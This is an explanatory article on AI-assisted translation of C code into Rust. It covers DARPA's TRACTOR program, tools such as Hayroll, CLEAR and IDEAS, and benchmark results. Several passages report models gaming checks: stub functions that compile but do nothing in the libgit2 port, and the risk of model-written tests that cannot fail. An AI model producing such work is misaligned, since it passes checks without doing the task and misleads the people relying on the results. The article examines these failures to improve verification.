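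Hayroll handles macros by relying on C2Rust's literal translation. Before translation, Hayroll inserts tags around the code that each macro will produce. The tags are valid C that has no effect when it runs, such as a text string before and after a statement, and they record the macro's name and position. C2Rust translates the tags along with everything else. Hayroll then finds them in the Rust, moves the code between them into a Rust function or macro, puts a call in its place and deletes the tags. C2Rust needs no changes. A language model might drop or rearrange the tags, so this has to happen before CRISP's model works on the code.

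Some C macros have no Rust counterpart because a C macro can stand for any run of text, including half a statement, while a Rust function or macro has to produce a complete piece of syntax. Hayroll leaves these macros expanded, as C2Rust would. It does the same for macros that use local variables from the surrounding code without taking them as arguments, and for some other kinds it cannot yet tag.

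Peng and colleagues presented their results at PLDI, a programming-language conference, in June 2026. They tested Hayroll on 62,821 lines of C:

| C code | Macro uses | Kept as Rust functions or macros |
|---|---|---|
| 33 programs from CRUST-Bench | 1,407 | 699 (50%) |
| LibmCS | 597 | 574 (96%) |
| zlib, a compression library | 1,930 | 820 (42%) |
| Total | 3,934 | 2,093 (53%) |

Hayroll kept 74% of the macros that do stand for a complete piece of syntax. Its output passed the same tests as C2Rust's, except for some precision checks in LibmCS. Those checks assume 64-bit numbers and failed, as expected, with an option that reduces them to 32 bits. These results show only that Hayroll rarely breaks what C2Rust gets right, because Peng and colleagues first removed every program that did not work in C or that C2Rust could not translate correctly. That left 33 of the 100 CRUST-Bench programs.

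Hayroll takes about 20 times as long as C2Rust alone, but still less than three seconds per thousand lines. The number of build options is a more serious limit. Zlib has too many for Hayroll to explore, so Peng and colleagues restricted it to five.

Hayroll also creates extra work for CRISP. The original `FLT_UWORD_IS_FINITE` macro only compares a number, but Hayroll's version is an unsafe function that takes a raw pointer to the number, and the model then has to remove that pointer. Since Rust compiles optional code only when its option is on, CRISP would also have to build and test several configurations to check every rewrite. The January feature list does not mention testing multiple configurations.

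### What would CLEAR have to prove?

CLEAR stands for Concurrent LLVM Equivalence Analysis through Refinement. Clang and the standard Rust compiler both use the LLVM compiler framework and translate source code into LLVM's intermediate language before producing machine code, so a tool can compare C and Rust programs in that common form. *RustMC* (Pearce, Lange and O'Keeffe, 2025) uses the same common form to check concurrent Rust programs together with any C code they call.

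Galois plans to base CLEAR on Vellvm, a formal semantics for the intermediate language. A formal semantics defines mathematically what each instruction does, precisely enough for a computer to check proofs about programs. Vellvm originally covered only sequential programs, which do one thing at a time. CLEAR is for concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once, so it needs a definition of how threads affect one another through shared memory.

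Concurrency also changes what it means for two programs to behave alike. If one thread prints A and another prints B, the C program may print AB on one run and BA on the next. A Rust version that always prints AB is still a correct translation, because AB is one of the C program's possible outputs. This relation, in which the new program can do only what the original could have done, is called refinement.

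Galois calls CLEAR a "testing tool" but also writes that it "formally verifies" that the two programs are equivalent, which is a stronger claim. A testing tool could run both programs on the same inputs and compare traces of what each does, but it would find differences only in those runs. With threads, a single input can lead to many different runs, since two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Formal verification would need a proof that covers every input and every interleaving.

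The evidence so far supports only the more modest claim, and only as a plan. Galois describes the method as cross-checking execution traces, which is testing, and CLEAR appears to have no public code, paper or results. Vellvm could still make such tests more rigorous than comparing printed output, since it defines exactly which behaviors the original program allows. RustMC comes closer to verification because it systematically explores how threads can interleave, but it looks for errors in one program rather than comparing two. Alvin Cheung of the ForCLift team, which also wants proofs, calls extending its method to C-to-Rust translation "still a complex and unsolved problem", Barrett-Wilt reports.

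Even a complete proof would depend on which behavior the Rust has to match. In Wallach's password program, the correct password has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to mark the end, so the password needs nine bytes but its buffer holds only eight. The C standard therefore leaves the program's behavior undefined even when the user types the right password. Under the usual definition of refinement, a translation may then do anything, including reject that password. In principle, Okhravi and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the Rust should match whatever the compiled C program consistently does, even if the standard leaves it undefined. For now, their automated scoring skips tests known to involve undefined behavior. Galois' description of CLEAR does not specify which rule it will follow.

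## How well does AI-assisted translation work, and how can anyone tell?

Researchers judge a Rust translation by whether it compiles, contains no unsafe code, passes tests and is idiomatic. Tools built on recent language models can produce Rust that compiles and contains no unsafe code even for a large program, and their translations of small programs usually pass the tests too. Idiomatic code is harder to produce. It is also hard to show that the Rust behaves like the C on untested inputs.

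### What each measure misses

Compiling is the easiest standard to check, but a function that does nothing can meet it. When Intel's tool translated a large Git library, the model left several file operations as stubs (placeholders with no real content), and the compiler accepted them.

The compiler can also refuse to build a module that contains unsafe blocks, if the module begins with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. Passing this check is strong evidence of memory safety, though the module still relies on Rust's own libraries, which contain unsafe code. Bae (2026) reports in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers found bugs in those libraries, including some that let safe code trigger undefined behavior.

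A Rust translation can pass every test and still be written like C. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested 26 combinations of models and settings on porting cmark, a Markdown parser, from C to Rust. Five of the ports passed every test, but none counted as a real migration. Claude Opus 5's port passed all 4,184 checks, but the judges rejected it because it reproduced the C data structures field by field, "transliterated into unsafe Rust", which is roughly what C2Rust does.

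Whether code is idiomatic is partly a matter of taste, so researchers often use the number of warnings from Clippy, Rust's standard style checker, as a rough measure. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first translates C into Rust that may be unsafe, then rewrites it as idiomatic Rust, running the program's tests at both stages. On a sample of 50 C projects, the tool completed the first stage for 32 and the second for only eight.

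### TRACTOR's own evaluation

By September 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's benchmark for TRACTOR had two batteries of test projects and three milestone projects, according to Okhravi and colleagues. The laboratory publishes them, so outsiders can use them.

Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, gave a first progress report in early 2026. The evaluators had tested the six teams' tools on "microbenchmarks", small C programs written for the purpose, some with deliberately awkward features. He showed charts of translation failures and how idiomatic the translated code was, but said it was too early to call any team a winner or loser.

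CRISP appears to have no published scores. Galois' project page gives none, and *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on another translation tool, reports that TRACTOR's first evaluation report combines the teams' results. The most detailed public results from a TRACTOR team are Intel's.

### Intel's results with IDEAS

In Intel's tool, IDEAS, conventional software chooses the order of translation and selects the C and Rust code needed for each step. A general language model then translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time. IDEAS rejects any unsafe code in the main translation and puts the unsafe wrappers that C callers need in a separate layer. When tests are available, IDEAS links the new Rust into the remaining C program and runs the tests before continuing.

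In August 2026, Arvinte and Cornelius reported results on TRACTOR's second battery, which has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. The projects use features that make memory safety difficult, such as untyped pointers and manual memory allocation. A project counts as complete only if it passes all its tests.

| Model | Complete without test feedback | Complete with test feedback | Individual tests passed with feedback |
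|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 99.4% |

These are high scores for safe Rust, and newer models have since replaced both models. However, some projects have only one test, and the tests cover only behavior that the C standard defines. The scores with feedback also seem to come from the same tests that IDEAS used to correct the model, so they may overstate how well the programs would do on new tests.

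The team also tried IDEAS on a much larger program, the command-line example for libgit2, a library that implements the Git version-control system. This time the team withheld the existing tests to find out whether a developer could repair a safe but untested translation with little effort. Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of Rust. The translation covered about 4,600 separate items at an average cost of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. The result compiled and had no unsafe blocks.

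The translated version of Git did not work properly. The `help` command ran, but others crashed immediately, including `blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file. One cause was that the code compared two memory addresses instead of the contents stored there. Both comparisons are memory-safe, so the compiler did not report an error. The file operations were still stubs, and parts of the code that stores Git's data were missing.

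A developer using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an ordinary code editor repaired these faults in eight hours, with $6.50 in model fees. The repaired program then ran libgit2's benchmark script without crashing, and `blame` gave exactly the right output on the Git project's own repository. Arvinte and Cornelius report no such comparison for any other command. The experiment shows that some serious faults in a large translation take little time or money to fix once someone notices them, but it doesn't show how many remain.

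### CRUST-Bench, from 15% to about 80%

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to follow progress over time. It collects 100 open-source C projects with an average of 958 lines. Each has a handwritten safe Rust interface, with the data types and function signatures but no function bodies, and tests adapted from the C originals to match it. A model must fill in the bodies so that the project compiles and passes every test. DARPA partly funded the work under the same agreement that funds CRISP, and the University of Texas at Austin is a partner in both.

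The table gives the number of projects solved. "Repair" means up to three further rounds in which the model received compiler errors and failed tests.

| Model | Results published | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | early 2025 | 15 | 37 |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 19 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4 | August 2025 | 22 | 40 |
| GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | about 80 each | not given |

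The 2026 figures come from *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026). Its main experiments used 20 of the more complex projects, where Opus 4.8 passed the tests in 32% of its attempts without compiler feedback and 61% with it. Both models are now a generation old, so higher scores are probably possible today.

The benchmark is easier than TRACTOR's task in one important way, because the handwritten interface already specifies which function owns a piece of data and which only borrows it. Annotators spent about an hour and a half per project working this out. In the 2025 experiments, the models also received the tests in advance. Where Khatry and colleagues could measure it, the original C tests ran only 67% of the code on average. The projects have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

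### Does it help to start from C2Rust's output?

CRISP depends on the idea that a language model does better when it starts from a complete translation by C2Rust. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven utilities from GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands. The tool splits C2Rust's output into small pieces and asks a model to make each one safer, starting with functions that others call. After every change, it compiles the program and runs the tests. If repeated attempts fail, it keeps C2Rust's unsafe version of that piece.

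All seven programs still passed their tests, but the amount of unsafe code fell by at most 28% and the number of raw pointers by at most 38%. One reason may be that the tool doesn't redesign data structures, so a function that uses a structure full of raw pointers must still handle them. *ENCRUST* (2026) presents a later tool that also starts from C2Rust but converts data structures. It cut unsafe lines by 46% on the same seven programs, which again passed all their tests.

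A person working with a model got further in *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026). Sartakov used C2Rust to translate iodine, a program that carries internet traffic inside domain-name queries. A model then rewrote the translation one function at a time. After each change, the program had to compile and then carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds.

The port took 37 developer-hours for about 12,500 lines of C, or roughly 340 lines an hour. Immunant's developers each managed fewer than 2,500 lines a month on the rav1d video decoder. Rav1d was a harder job because it has many threads and strict speed requirements, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models now save much of the labor.

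Almost all the function signatures in the finished iodine are safe. It still has 198 of the 463 low-level pointer and memory operations that Sartakov counted in C2Rust's version, mostly where the program exchanges data with C code or the operating system. Several faults appeared only when the program ran. In one case, the model put locks around three global variables in a single step. The new version compiled and connected but then transferred no data, because parts of it were waiting for each other.

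Neither C2SaferRust nor the iodine port shows whether C2Rust's output is the best starting point, because neither study compares it with a direct translation of the same program by the same model. Both benefited from having a working program at every stage, which C2Rust can't always supply. *ORBIT* reports that when C2Rust was run on 24 CRUST-Bench programs, 15 of the translations compiled and only five passed their tests, mainly because the others crashed.

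### Using the old program to check the new one

Google checked a translation far more thoroughly than any of these projects did. Its engineers used Gemini to rewrite giflib, a widely used C library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes the project, and a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), gives the details.

Gemini wrote the first version, but people had to correct its handling of ownership and of the boundary with C code. The engineers then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both libraries and required identical images. They also used differential fuzzing, in which a program generates unusual inputs, feeds each one to both libraries and reports any difference. The fuzzing ran for six days and tested 200 million inputs.

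The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C. The decompression code mishandled a rare case, and an earlier patch had introduced a write past the end of a block of memory. Outside researchers later reported the second fault as a security vulnerability, CVE-2026-26740. By then Google's production systems were running the Rust version, which did not have the vulnerability.

Differential fuzzing doesn't need a test suite, because the C program's output serves as the expected result. It suits giflib especially well because an image decoder takes a file and returns pixels, so a computer can compare the C and Rust outputs millions of times without help. It would be much harder to apply to a program like iodine, whose behavior depends on timing and on replies from other machines.

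Google was confident enough to remove the sandbox that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which reduced delays. Without the sandbox, any remaining memory error could do more damage, for example one in the code that connects the Rust library to C callers.

### What should count as equivalent?

Google had 30 million GIF files available. Many owners of old C code have few tests and no such collection, so Intel tried having a model write the tests. It gave Claude Mythos Preview 68 C libraries from TRACTOR's second battery and told it to exercise every branch without triggering undefined behavior. The tests reached 88% of branches on average, at an average cost of $13 per library. IDEAS's results were no worse when it used these tests for feedback instead of the expert-written ones. None of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect much larger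 programs to need a different design.

Running a branch once does not show that it is correct. A function that adds two unsigned numbers has no branches, so a single test covers it completely. If that test uses small numbers, it will not show whether the Rust handles overflow as the C does.

A model can also write a test that always passes. IDEAS has the model write some tests in the same request as the code they check. For each translated data structure, the model writes functions that convert it from C to Rust and back, plus a test that the data is unchanged after the round trip. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that the model may write converters that do nothing useful or a test that cannot fail. The risk is smaller for the tests that Mythos Preview wrote, because it worked from the C code alone, before any translation existed. Another safeguard would be to insert errors on purpose and confirm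 that the tests catch them.

Even a perfect comparison wouldn't settle whether to keep the C program's bugs. The C version of Wallach's greeting program crashes if the user gives no name, so a strict comparison would mark the handwritten Rust version as wrong for not crashing, although most programmers would prefer it. TRACTOR's tests skip cases like this one because the C standard leaves them undefined. But many unwanted behaviors are well defined, and someone has to decide whether to keep them, since other software may depend on them.

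A written specification could settle such questions, but most programs don't have one. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of Galois argues that nobody could write a precise and coherent one for most software, with exceptions such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and parsers. He notes that an old system may be its own specification, in which case any change violates it.

His argument explains why the two halves of TRACTOR's goal differ so much in difficulty. Memory safety has a short, exact definition that the Rust compiler can enforce. The only complete description of everything else the program does is usually the C code, bugs included. Wallach suggests prioritizing parsers. They handle untrusted data, and he says those written by hand in C or C++ arguably account for 80% of reported vulnerabilities. Parsers are also among the easiest programs to specify and, as giflib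 showed, to compare automatically.

### Is TRACTOR still needed?

When DARPA announced TRACTOR in 2024, it quoted Wallach as saying that chatbots' translations were "often very good, but not always". By early 2026, he was asking in his slides whether TRACTOR was still needed, given how much language models had improved.

There is a good case that translation itself doesn't need specialized AI. General models went from solving 15 CRUST-Bench projects at the first attempt to about 80 in little more than a year. In *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026), a small model trained for the task solved about 87% of the test programs, but Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, solved 90% with Sonnet 4.6. AI agents also translated the 535,000 lines of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in July 2026, a rewrite listed in Botmonster Tech's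 *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

Specialized tools also seem to help strong models less than weak ones. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, whose work TRACTOR partly funded, built a system that checks Rust code while the model is writing it. Compared with ordinary compiler feedback, it raised the share of correct translations from 40% to 54% for Kimi K2.7, but only from 61% to 62% for Opus 4.8.

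Wallach answers that translation was only ever part of the problem. For TRACTOR to succeed, a team has to be willing to give up C code that it has relied on for years, and that takes evidence that the Rust does the same job. Better models don't automatically provide that evidence. The first libgit2 translation compiled without unsafe code but crashed on basic commands, and Opus 5's port of cmark passed every test but still wasn't safe Rust.

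General models also still fail often on harder migrations. Vals AI's *Code Migration* benchmark tests them on moving programs from COBOL to Java and between modern languages. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.7% at about $44 per test. The benchmark is not specific to C and Rust, so its scores are weak evidence of the exact success rate for translating C into Rust.

Galois argues more broadly against relying on AI alone, citing compiler errors, limits on how much text a model can process, and hallucinations. Compiler errors are now less of a problem. In the libgit2 translation, no item failed to compile more than four times in a row. Models can still hallucinate, in the sense of producing plausible code that does the wrong thing.

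The evidence supports Wallach on checking and the skeptics on translation. A specialized translator now has to outperform an ordinary coding agent that can run the compiler and tests itself, and Galois has not published a comparison of CRISP with such an agent. Tools that generate trustworthy tests or compare two programs would be useful whichever model wrote the Rust, and more so as models make it easy to produce more code than people can review.
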